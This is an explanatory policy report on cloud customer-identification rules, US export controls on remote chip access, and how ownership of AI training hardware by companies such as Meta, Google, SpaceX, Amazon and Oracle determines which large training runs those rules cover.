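# AI training on company-owned hardware and the limits of cloud customer-identification rules

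## What are customer-identification rules for cloud computing?

Customer-identification rules for cloud computing legally require companies that rent out computing hardware to find out who their customers are, check what those customers tell them and keep a record. They are also called know-your-customer (KYC) rules, after the banking regulations they were modelled on. The rules matter for artificial intelligence because training the most capable models takes a very large number of specialised chips, which many developers rent. A government that can learn who rents chips in such quantities can learn who is probably training a large model. However, some developers train on chips that they or their parent companies own, and a rule about customers does not obviously apply to them because they are not renting.

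### Why frontier training takes tens of thousands of chips

"Compute" is the processing power used to train or run AI models, and it is measured in operations. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) defines an operation as a single calculation on computer hardware, typically the multiplication or addition of two numbers. A training run is one continuous process in which a model learns from data, and its size is the total number of operations it takes. As of mid-2026, the largest run of known size was the one that produced Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that it took about 5 × 10^26 operations, a 5 followed by 26 zeros. The group also estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models, those at or near the highest level of capability, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

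The Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has a theoretical top speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second, the figure that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses as its reference point. At that speed, one H100 would need about 8,000 years for a training run the size of Grok 4's, and finishing in 100 days would take about 29,000 of them. The true number is higher because real chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. If they ran at 40 percent of their top speed, an assumption made here only for illustration, finishing in 100 days would take about 73,000.

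A developer cannot avoid this by running a few chips for years. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months are uneconomic, because chips and training methods improve so fast that a rival who started later could overtake the developer. Beyond that point, performing more operations requires more chips working at once. Reported training runs are consistent with this. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 older Nvidia chips for 90 to 100 days, and an Epoch AI researcher's estimate that a run of 10^27 operations would take at least 200,000 chips. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, which it released in 2026, on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Grace Blackwell chips, according to Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*.

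The chips also have to work together during training. Each one does part of the calculation, then exchanges results with the others before the next step begins. The trade publication Converge Digest, covering a talk by a Meta engineer, describes thousands of chips so closely synchronized that one machine's failure could stall the whole job. A cluster is a set of AI chips networked closely enough to work on one training run. Meta once emptied five neighbouring data centers, dug new trenches for fiber and built robots to move the racks to get enough power and cooling for one cluster of 129,000 H100s.

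A cluster can span more than one building. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the technology of the time required chips to be in one physical location. But Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes a cluster that links tens of thousands of chips across several data center buildings in one region. Shilov (2026) reported in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that, by November 2026, limits on power and cooling were pushing clusters of more than 100,000 chips beyond single data centers.

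### Four ways to get compute

Hardware on this scale is expensive. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of one Amazon campus, in New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion. Companies that run very large data centers, such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, are called hyperscalers. Most of them use part of their capacity themselves and rent out the rest, often as infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the customer rents the hardware and chooses what software to run on it. According to Heim and colleagues, AI developers often get their compute this way because of the upfront cost of building their own data centers.

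Renting is only one way for a developer to get a cluster. The options differ in who owns the chips and who trains on them.

| Arrangement | Who owns the chips | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rental | A provider that serves many customers | Anthropic's use of Nvidia chips in Amazon's cloud |
| Partner-owned cluster | Another company, which dedicates the cluster to one developer under a long-term contract, often with investment ties between the two | Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which serves Anthropic |
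| Self-owned cluster | The company that trains on it | SpaceX's data centers, where they serve its own AI unit |
| In-house training | A hyperscaler, whose own AI division does the training | Meta's Prometheus cluster |

Whether a cluster is self-owned depends on who owns the chips. A developer that installs its own chips in a leased hall has a self-owned cluster, because the landlord supplies space, power and cooling but no compute.

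A company can also use a great deal of compute without owning it. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to companies that own very large numbers of chips. In *Inside Prometheus*, Meta engineers Lee, Bayani and colleagues (2026) credit the company's own infrastructure, including the Prometheus cluster, with making its Muse models possible.

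Customer-identification rules are an awkward fit for partner-owned clusters. Such a cluster is formally a rental, but the provider hardly needs a rule to learn who its customer is. For example, Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle campus held about 700,000 of Amazon's own Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, and presumes that Anthropic was their sole or main user.

Some companies use more than one arrangement. Anthropic combines ordinary rental with a partner-owned cluster. SpaceX trains models on its own hardware and has begun to rent some of it to Anthropic and Google, so it is both a provider and its own user.

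### Know-your-customer duties in banking

Banks have had duties of this kind the longest. Governments introduced them to fight money laundering, and later terrorist financing, reasoning that criminals need banks and that banks are better placed than the police to notice who their customers are. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes the American version, which rests mainly on the Bank Secrecy Act and the USA PATRIOT Act.

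A bank first identifies the customer. If the customer is a company, the bank also identifies its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately control it or own a large part of it, so that they cannot use a shell company to hide their identity. The bank then rates the customer's risk and checks customers who seem riskier more closely. It keeps records, monitors the account after opening it, and reports suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the US Treasury. It refuses service to any customer it cannot identify. Proposals for cloud computing have borrowed the duties to identify, record, report and refuse.

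The record of these duties in banking is mixed. From 1972 to 1985, American regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so customers learned to break large sums into smaller ones. Congress later made this practice, called structuring, a crime. Compliance is also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that it cost American financial institutions $40.7 billion in 2022.

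A developer could imitate structuring by splitting its work among several providers, each of which would see only a modest customer. Identifying customers should cost far less than it does in banking, since few providers have clusters large enough for frontier training and few customers want one. Providers also know different things about their customers than banks do. They know how many chips a customer has and for how long, because they bill by the hour, but they normally cannot see the customer's code or data. Some design their services so that they cannot look.

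### What the rules are for

The idea reached cloud computing in stages. Executive Order 13984, issued in January 2021, addressed cyberattacks. In 2023, Microsoft and a number of researchers proposed similar checks for large-scale AI compute, and in early 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would require American providers to identify their foreign customers. These steps serve three purposes, each requiring somewhat different information.

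The oldest purpose of these rules is to identify cyberattackers. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, note that the 2021 order would have providers vet foreign users in light of cyber risks. A person who attacks a network from rented machines leaves a trail to the provider, but it helps identify the attacker only if the provider knows who rented the machines. A small customer can matter as much as a large one for this purpose, since an attack may need very little compute.

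Another purpose is to stop foreign rivals from renting chips that they cannot buy. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Egan and Heim pointed out a year later that a Chinese company could still use the same chips over the internet, because the controls covered the physical goods. They argued against a blanket ban on such rentals, which they thought would take business from American providers and push China towards its own suppliers. In their view, remote access gives a government finer control than a sale does, because a provider can restrict or end a rental at any time, while nobody can recall an exported chip or govern its use. To use that control, the government must first know who the customer is, and who controls a customer registered elsewhere.

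The purpose closest to AI safety is to give governments sight of large training runs. Frontier development happens mostly inside private companies, and Heim and colleagues warn that governments often depend on what those companies choose to report. A provider has its own records of the same activity. From its bills it can work out a ceiling on the size of any run:

operations ≤ number of chips × top speed of each chip × time

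For example, a customer with 50,000 H100s for 30 days can perform at most about 2.6 × 10^26 operations. Any one model may have used far fewer, because the customer could have trained several models or used the chips to answer users' questions. Heim and colleagues think a provider could often tell these uses apart without reading any code. A large training run keeps tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with recognisable patterns of communication and little outside traffic. They are less confident that a provider could identify training if the customer tried to disguise it.

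This kind of visibility requires knowing about domestic customers as well as foreign ones. A rule aimed at cyberattackers or foreign rivals can work without covering any American developers.

### Why advocates of a halt took an interest

Some people want governments to be able to order a temporary or conditional halt to frontier training runs. Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom works with the campaign group PauseAI, argue for a "Compute Pause Button". They believe that very capable models could cause catastrophic harm, up to a permanent loss of human control, and that rules on how companies use a finished model come too late. A halt must therefore apply to training, which requires compute that governments can count.

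Customer identification is one part of their design, alongside registers of chips, limits on chip production and locks built into the hardware. Large cloud providers would have to verify any customer who wanted compute above a set threshold, and deny that much compute to anyone unverified. They would also ask what the project was, log its compute use and report anything suspicious. If a government then ordered a halt, it would already have a list of the customers able to carry out a large run, and a company other than the developer could act on the order.

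Heim and colleagues rate cutting off a customer's account as highly feasible, since cloud providers control their machines physically and through software and already do this routinely. Providers can also take milder steps, such as withholding compute until the developer proves that it has notified the government, reducing the number of chips available, or shutting down a single job.

Even after identifying a customer who had done nothing wrong, a provider would need a legal order or a term in its contract to cut that customer off, and the government would need a way to check whether the provider had obeyed. The rules still appeal to advocates of a halt because the provider can see how much computing power a customer uses, can cut the customer off, and does not itself own the model being trained.

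These rules assume that the cloud provider and its customer are different companies. When Meta trains a model on Prometheus, it owns the machines and already knows who is using them. Heim and colleagues argue that a company should not escape oversight by classing its use as internal, but when the provider and the user are the same company, there is no separate provider to identify the customer, report the training run or refuse the compute.

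## Which training runs do the existing rules leave out?

Two US rules come closest to covering large training runs on rented machines. The first, which the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024, would have required cloud providers to check the identity of their foreign customers and report any large AI models those customers trained, but it never took effect. The second, in force since 19 November 2026, requires export licenses for advanced chips in overseas data centers that supply a lot of compute to companies from China and certain other countries. Neither requires anyone to report a US company's training run, whether the company rents or owns its cluster. Owning the cluster matters mainly when the developer is foreign.

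### The 2021 order and the 2024 proposal

President Trump's Executive Order 13984, signed on 19 January 2021, instructed the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of any foreign person with an account. The department explained the problem in its January 2024 proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Foreign hackers rented American servers, attacked American targets from them and moved to new servers before investigators could catch up. Some rented through foreign resellers, who might not record their customers' identities. The order also let Commerce ban or restrict accounts held by particular foreigners, or from particular countries, if it found a pattern of attacks.

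The customer-identification rules first addressed AI in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Section 4.2(c) instructed Commerce to require a report whenever a foreign person used a US cloud provider to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Until Commerce defined such models itself, the order covered those trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster in a single data center with a top speed of 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that speed takes about 50,000 H100s.

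The January 2024 proposal would have carried out both orders. It would have required each provider to have a written customer identification program and certify it to Commerce every year. The provider would have collected each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses used to access the account. It would have verified the customer's identity before opening the account and kept the records for at least two years after the account closed or fell out of use. Violations could have brought civil or criminal penalties.

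A provider would also have to report a foreign customer's large training run within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about the run. The report would have to include at least the customer's identifying details and the existence of the run. Providers normally cannot see a customer's code, so the reporting duty depended heavily on how the proposal defined knowledge. It borrowed a broad definition from export law, under which a provider would count as knowing about a run if it was aware of a high probability of one or deliberately avoided the facts. Providers with strong security practices could apply for an exemption from the identity checks, but not from the training reports.

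The Commerce Department left the minimum size of a reportable model to later rules. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, advised the department to set and adjust a compute threshold.

The public comment period closed on 29 April 2024, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). The proposal reached the final-rule stage of the department's fall 2024 agenda, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024). On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. The revocation removed the instruction to require training reports but left the 2021 order on identity checks in place.

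The Commerce Department's proposed customer-identification rule for cloud providers binds nobody as of December 2026. Commerce appears neither to have finalised it nor to have formally withdrawn it. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still classed it as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) lists the proposed and final-stage rules on the spring 2025 agenda, and the cloud proposal is not among them. The list does include a separate proposal from September 2024 on reporting large training runs and clusters.

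Its definitions are still worth reading closely because they show what American officials counted as a cloud service when they had large AI models in mind, and because a later administration could revive them under the 2021 order.

### What counts as renting

The proposal defined an infrastructure-as-a-service product as one "offered to a consumer" that provides processing, storage, networks or other basic computing resources. The consumer can run its choice of software but typically does not control most of the hardware. In its commentary, Commerce described a consumer who contracts with a third party for access to machines. The proposal likewise defined a customer as anyone who contracts with a provider to create or maintain an account, and an account as a formal business relationship in which transactions are recorded.

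All of these definitions require two parties, so the proposal would not have applied to Meta's training on Prometheus, however large the run. SpaceX would have counted as a provider only for the machines it rents out, not for those its own AI unit trains on.

The definition is otherwise very broad. It includes free trials, and Commerce thought it would also cover proxy services and networks that deliver web content. The department estimated that 897 companies would need to set up an identification program, which would take each about 274 hours. A small company renting out virtual servers would therefore have had to write a program and certify it every year, while Meta would have had no such obligation for its in-house training.

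Partner-owned clusters probably count as rented computing. The proposal expressly covered "dedicated" products, in which one customer gets a whole physical machine, and gave bare-metal servers as an example. The definitions don't exempt a service for being very large, having a contract that runs for many years or serving only one customer. Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which serves Anthropic, looks like a dedicated service.

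Investment ties between the two companies do not change this. In one of the proposal's examples, a US company buys a stake in a foreign company and pays partly in credits for its own computing infrastructure. The investor must report the deal if it has reason to believe the foreign company will use the credits to train a large model covered by the proposal. Commerce had evidently noticed that cloud companies were investing in AI developers this way, but the duty in the example applies only because the developer is foreign.

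The classification is harder when the developer runs the hardware itself. Suppose a finance company buys 50,000 chips and leases them to a developer, which installs them in its own building and employs the engineers who maintain them. The developer controls the chips without owning them, whereas Commerce's commentary described consumers who neither manage nor control the underlying hardware. But the text says only that a consumer "typically" lacks this control, so a regulator could argue either way. A provider that only finances the equipment would also know much less about its use than Amazon knows about New Carlisle.

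Owning the building where a model is trained does not by itself create a duty to report the training. In one worked example, a US company trains a model for a foreign client on machines in a facility that someone else owns. The company must report the training, but the facility's owner does not have to.

A hyperscaler's AI division can also be a legally separate company. If a British subsidiary signed a contract to use its American parent's machines, it would be a foreign entity contracting with a US provider, so the rules could arguably cover it. But a hyperscaler could avoid the question by having an American subsidiary sign instead, or by having no internal contract.

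### What happens when the customer is American

Even where a cluster plainly counts as a cloud service, the proposal would have required little when the customer was American. The provider would have had to check whether the customer and all its beneficial owners (with the ownership threshold set at 25 percent) were US persons. If they all were, the rest of the rule would not have applied to the account.

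For the New Carlisle campus, Amazon would therefore have had to establish whether Anthropic and its beneficial owners were American. If they were, Amazon would not have had to verify anything further or report any training run, however large, even though the dedicated-server wording brings the cluster into the definition.

"US person" includes any company organised under American law and anyone located in the United States, so a Chinese company's American subsidiary would count. The provider would still have to verify the subsidiary's identity if it had a foreign beneficial owner. But training reports covered transactions "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person", so a provider would have had to judge whether the subsidiary was acting for its parent.

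The power to restrict accounts had the same limits, since Commerce could have used it only against foreign persons or countries that it connected with cyberattacks. Providers would have had at least 180 days to comply, and a restriction would have lapsed after a year unless the department extended it. A halt would require the government to cut off American developers that had not carried out cyberattacks, and the proposal would not have allowed this even if it had become law.

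Coverage also depended on the provider's nationality. Foreign subsidiaries of US cloud companies would not have counted as US providers, because commenters had objected that including them went beyond the 2021 order. They would still have needed an identification program if they resold a US provider's capacity, but not if they rented out their own machines. CSET pointed out that wholly foreign providers were also outside the Bureau's jurisdiction, and recommended that the United States agree on common requirements with its allies.

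### The remote-access rule of November 2026

An official reading of the export controls had long allowed companies in China to rent chips they could not buy. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, issued an opinion that they did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014 (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026).

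The new rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around chip restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The legal text, the Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a license to export advanced chips, re-export them or transfer them within a foreign country if the party doing so knows that they will go into a data center that supplies significant compute to certain companies. The requirement, in section 744.24 of the export regulations, applies when the company using the compute, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in Macau or in a group of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. The Bureau reviews applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban.

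"Significant" has a numerical meaning here, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives as more than 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the measure of chip power in US export controls. It multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of each operation. The H100's top speed is for 8-bit operations, which gives it a TPP of 15,832:

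12,000,000 ÷ (1,979 × 8) ≈ 758 H100s

The threshold is equivalent to 758 H100s, which is tiny by the standards of frontier training. At their theoretical top speed, that many chips would perform about 1.3 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, roughly a fortieth of the estimate for Grok 4. Meta's cluster of 129,000 H100s has about 170 times the threshold capacity. A cluster of more powerful chips would need fewer of them to reach the threshold. The rule therefore covers a lot of computing unrelated to frontier training, including the use of finished models to answer questions. A Chinese company is very unlikely to do a frontier training run on an overseas cluster below the threshold.

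An operator cannot avoid the rule just by spreading the chips over several buildings. The threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A developer could rent 700 chips from each of many unconnected operators for small, separate jobs. But assembling 50,000 H100s this way would take more than 70 operators, and networking their sites closely enough for one training run would probably make them linked.

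The rule also covers chips that have already left the United States. If an overseas data center later starts supplying a Chinese company above the threshold, whoever makes that change needs a license, even if they had no part in the original export. Operators that were already doing this before publication have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". The rule still applies if the chips are built into a foreign-made server.

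The Bureau's text requires data centers and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence", including on direct and indirect ownership by persons in the listed countries, so in practice overseas operators now have to know a good deal about their customers. This is the closest requirement to customer identification that either rule has put into force. But its purpose is to determine whether someone needs a license, and an operator whose customers are all American or French does not have to report any training runs to the government.

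The Bureau makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what an online shop or social media feed shows each user, because it says they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception depends on what the chips are used for, while the threshold depends only on how much compute the customer can use. A customer could use a cluster for recommendations one month and to train a language model the next, and an operator that cannot see the customer's code may have trouble telling which it is doing.

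The same document also added a license requirement for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that chips will reach buyers who are not allowed to have them. The requirement does not apply when the chips are for a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in the United States, as long as the exporter meets reporting requirements. The government will therefore learn something about the clusters that American companies build in these five countries, but not what the companies train on them.

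This exclusion does not lift the remote-access requirement. An American company does not need a license to ship chips to its own data center in Malaysia just because of the destination, but it still needs one if it knows that the data center will supply a Chinese developer with compute above the threshold.

The rule is an "interim final" rule, so it is already binding while the Bureau accepts comments until 19 January 2027. It also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required some data centers to get special authorisation to receive chips. The government never enforced that earlier rule.

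### The four arrangements under both rules

The table shows how the remote-access rule and the 2024 proposal, if it had become law, would apply to a US developer and a Chinese one. It assumes a cluster in Malaysia with tens of thousands of Nvidia chips. In the rental and partner-owned cases, an American cloud company owns the chips and offers the service itself. The US developer has only American beneficial owners, and the Chinese developer is training a language model large enough to count under the proposal.

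| Arrangement | Developer | 2024 proposal, if it had become law | Remote-access rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rental | US | Provider confirms that the customer is American; no training report | No license |
| Ordinary rental | Chinese | Identity check and training report | License |
| Partner-owned cluster | US | Provider confirms that the customer is American; no training report | No license |
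| Partner-owned cluster | Chinese | Identity check and training report | License |
| Self-owned cluster | US | Nothing, because there is no provider | No license |
| Self-owned cluster | Chinese | Nothing, because there is no US provider | Older controls already require a license to supply the chips |
| In-house training | US | Nothing, because there is no outside customer | No license |
| In-house training | Chinese | Nothing, because there is no US provider | Older controls already require a license to supply the chips |

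The only difference between owning and renting for the US developer is a brief nationality check. The 2024 proposal would have applied to the Chinese developer's rented machines but not to those it owned. The export rules come much closer to treating owning and renting alike, because the government already required a license to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, and the remote-access rule extends a similar requirement to chips that such a company uses without owning.

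Which rules apply depends partly on who owns the cluster. If a Malaysian company owned the chips and rented them to the Chinese developer, the 2024 proposal would not apply, since the provider would be foreign and would not be reselling an American service. The remote-access rule would still apply, because it covers chips based on American technology even when their owners are foreign.

The cluster's location matters even more. If the cluster were in Ohio and the chips never left the United States, there would be no export and no in-country transfer, which in export law means a transfer within a foreign country. On its face, the remote-access rule would then not apply to a Chinese developer renting the machines. The 2024 proposal would have applied, but it is not in force.

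Neither rule would have much effect on a Chinese developer that trains in China on Chinese-made chips. It uses no American cloud provider that could identify it, and the remote-access rule controls the supply of specified chips to data centers, not training itself.

### Deliberate and accidental omissions

The rules exclude US developers by design. The 2021 order was a response to foreign hackers, and it relied mainly on a law that lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners in a declared emergency. Both the order and the remote-access rule can serve their purposes without covering a US company that trains on its own machines.

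Neither rule was designed to let the government see all large training runs, so the omission is a gap only if someone expects the rules to do that. State laws and the EU's AI Act place some duties directly on developers, regardless of who owns the hardware.

Commerce also deliberately chose the recommender-system exception and the exclusion of foreign subsidiaries, and it publicly gave reasons for each, though one may disagree with these choices.

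The gap for a Chinese developer renting chips inside the United States is harder to justify. The government now requires a license to supply the chips if the data center is in Malaysia, but neither rule has an equivalent requirement if it is in Ohio. This is probably because the 2024 proposal would have made American providers identify such a customer and report its large training runs, and the later remote-access rule did not replace that part.

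Even the 2024 proposal would not have covered a foreign company whose American subsidiary bought chips and trained on them in the United States. The subsidiary would have no cloud provider, and the chips would not cross a border. Other laws, such as those that let the government review foreign investments, might still apply. But the proposal was meant to reveal when foreigners trained large models, so this gap runs against its purpose, and nothing in the text suggests that Commerce intended it.

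The provisional definition in Executive Order 14110 had a different flaw. It referred to a cluster in a single data center, so it might have excluded even a very large cluster that, like Prometheus, was spread over several buildings. The 2026 rule addresses this with its concept of linked data centers, which a future reporting rule could borrow.

The simplest way to extend the 2024 proposal would be to cover American customers as well as foreign ones. Amazon would then have to report Anthropic's large training runs at New Carlisle, and Microsoft would have to report OpenAI's on the machines it rents to them. Google, Meta and SpaceX would still have nothing to report when they trained on their own chips. The change would treat American developers differently depending on whether they rent or own their hardware, which the present rules hardly do, and it would give a developer that didn't want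 its runs reported a reason to buy its own cluster.

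## Who owns the hardware on which frontier models are trained?

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, other companies owned about half of the compute that the five leading US developers used. Google and Meta owned most of the rest and trained on it themselves, and SpaceX owned a smaller share. These estimates cover all the compute the developers used, including chips used to answer users' questions, because no public source separates out training.

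### Ownership worldwide

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of global AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts Google's share at about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, and about three quarters of that share is TPUs, chips Google designed itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5 percent.

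To add up different kinds of chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100 equivalents. It divides a chip's top speed in 8-bit operations by the H100's, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. Two chips with the same rating can perform differently in practice.

Few companies say how many AI chips they own, so estimates start from chip makers' sales. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among the hyperscalers using analysts' estimates, then adjusts the result where a company's capital spending suggests a different figure. It runs the calculation many times with inputs drawn from a range. The median estimate for Google's total at the end of 2025 is 5.0 million H100 equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of about 4.2 to 5.9 million.

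The interval does not capture every source of error. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves out smuggled chips, assigns a significant minority of the world's compute to unnamed "other" owners, and mostly counts chips when the vendor delivers them, which can be months before anyone switches them on. It also attributes ownership informally, so Epoch AI may credit an entire data center to a technology company even if outside investors own part of it.

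Much of this compute is not used for frontier models. OpenAI used only about 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five leading developers together probably used less than half, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. The rest includes chips rented to other cloud customers and chips that run recommender systems.

### The five largest sites

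Epoch AI also tracks individual data centers, and its list covered 99 in late November 2026. The 86 sites on the list in September held an estimated 44 percent of global AI compute, according to *AI data centers*. The table gives Epoch AI's November figures for the five largest.

| Site | H100 equivalents | Chip owner | Users | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,475,000 | SpaceX | SpaceX, Anthropic | Self-owned, partly rented out |
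| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 1,019,000 | Oracle | OpenAI | Partner-owned |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 818,000 | Amazon | Anthropic | Partner-owned |
| Prometheus, Ohio | 770,000 | Meta | Meta | In-house |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 769,000 | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | Rental and in-house |

A site may contain more than one cluster, because Epoch AI groups buildings within about 10 kilometres of each other that share an owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. If each of the five sites could work as one cluster at 40 percent of its top speed, Colossus 2 could repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's in about five days and the smallest site could do it in under ten, so all five would be big enough for a frontier run. The owner of the largest site trains on it, and the next two largest serve other companies' developers.

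### Google and Meta

Google trains its Gemini models in-house, on its own chips. Its finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute served the cloud division in 2025. That half includes chips rented to outsiders such as Anthropic and chips that run Gemini for business customers. From this and a few other pieces of evidence, Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind used 46 percent of Google's working AI chips, or about 1.6 million H100 equivalents. The interval is wide (1.0 to 2.5 million) because Google does not publish the split.

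Google has no site among the five largest because it spreads its chips across many sites. In June 2026 Epoch AI listed 17 Google sites, some still under construction. The biggest, in Pryor, Oklahoma, had about 310,000 H100 equivalents. The list does not show which sites DeepMind trains on.

Meta is in a similar position but has no established cloud business. It owned about 2.3 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, which it divided between its AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and its recommender systems. Epoch AI estimates the division's share at about half, with an interval from a third to four fifths. It calls this estimate "pretty rough" and bases it partly on an off-hand remark by analysts on a podcast.

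Meta also rents hardware. In late 2025 it signed or reportedly signed contracts with four cloud companies: $14.2 billion with CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips, $10 billion with Google, about $20 billion with Oracle and $3 billion with Nebius. The CoreWeave contract runs to the end of 2031. Little of this capacity was working by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate of Meta's rented compute then is 91,000 H100 equivalents, less than a tenth of what the AI division used.

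### SpaceX

xAI was once the only large independent developer that owned most of its compute. SpaceX has since bought it and now calls the unit SpaceXAI. Its main sites are Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, near Memphis. SpaceX's securities filing from May 2026 puts the two together at about 1.0 gigawatts of computing power. The filing also reports that depreciation on AI chips rose by $1.67 billion in 2025, which is what one would expect of a company that carries the chips on its own books rather than paying a cloud bill. Outside investors own part of some of its data centers, however.

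SpaceXAI has also been a cloud customer. xAI trained its Grok 2 model on 20,000 H100s that it rented from Oracle in 2024, and it may still be using them.

In May 2026 SpaceX also became a large provider. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, and part of Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month. Google agreed to rent 110,000 chips for $920 million a month from October, and a smaller developer, Reflection AI, signed a deal worth $150 million a month. Epoch AI estimates that the Anthropic deal left SpaceXAI with about 1.1 million of SpaceX's 1.4 million H100 equivalents in mid-2026. The Google deal removes roughly another 280,000, although Colossus 2 is still growing.

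Until May, the owner of Colossus 1 used it for its own training. The same chips at the same site now serve one outside developer, much as those at New Carlisle do. A customer-identification rule that covered American customers would therefore apply to Colossus 1, but would stop applying if SpaceX took the site back for its own training.

### OpenAI and Microsoft

Epoch AI names Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers in 2026. OpenAI disclosed that it used 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts that into 1.74 million H100 equivalents by assuming that OpenAI's chips match the mix Nvidia was selling at the time. This estimate is probably the most reliable of those for developers that rent their hardware, because a separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives a similar figure of 1.64 million.

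Some of OpenAI's capacity is in clusters that its partners built for it under the name Stargate. Oracle owns the chips at the largest one in operation, in Abilene, Texas. On Epoch AI's June 2026 list, Oracle was also the owner at planned Stargate sites in Michigan, New Mexico, Wisconsin and elsewhere in Texas. The Japanese investment group SoftBank was listed as the owner at Lordstown, Ohio, and Milam County, Texas, and the Emirati company G42 at a site in the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI was the only listed user at all of these sites.

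Microsoft's sites are harder to classify because OpenAI and Microsoft both use the Fairwater campuses in Atlanta and Wisconsin, and there is no public data on how much of the capacity each company uses. Microsoft's AI division trains its own models, though Epoch AI thinks it uses much less compute than its counterparts at Google and Meta.

Microsoft also rents chips from smaller cloud companies and rents them out again to its own customers, so the company that owns the chips may have no dealings with the developer that trains on them. Microsoft was almost certainly the customer that supplied 72 percent of the 2025 revenue of CoreWeave, one of these smaller companies.

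### Anthropic

Anthropic used about 1.2 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, with an interval from 0.8 to 1.7 million. The estimate relies mainly on an OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's. A rival's estimate is weaker evidence than a company's own disclosure, and this one fits poorly with reported spending, since Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year could explain the difference.

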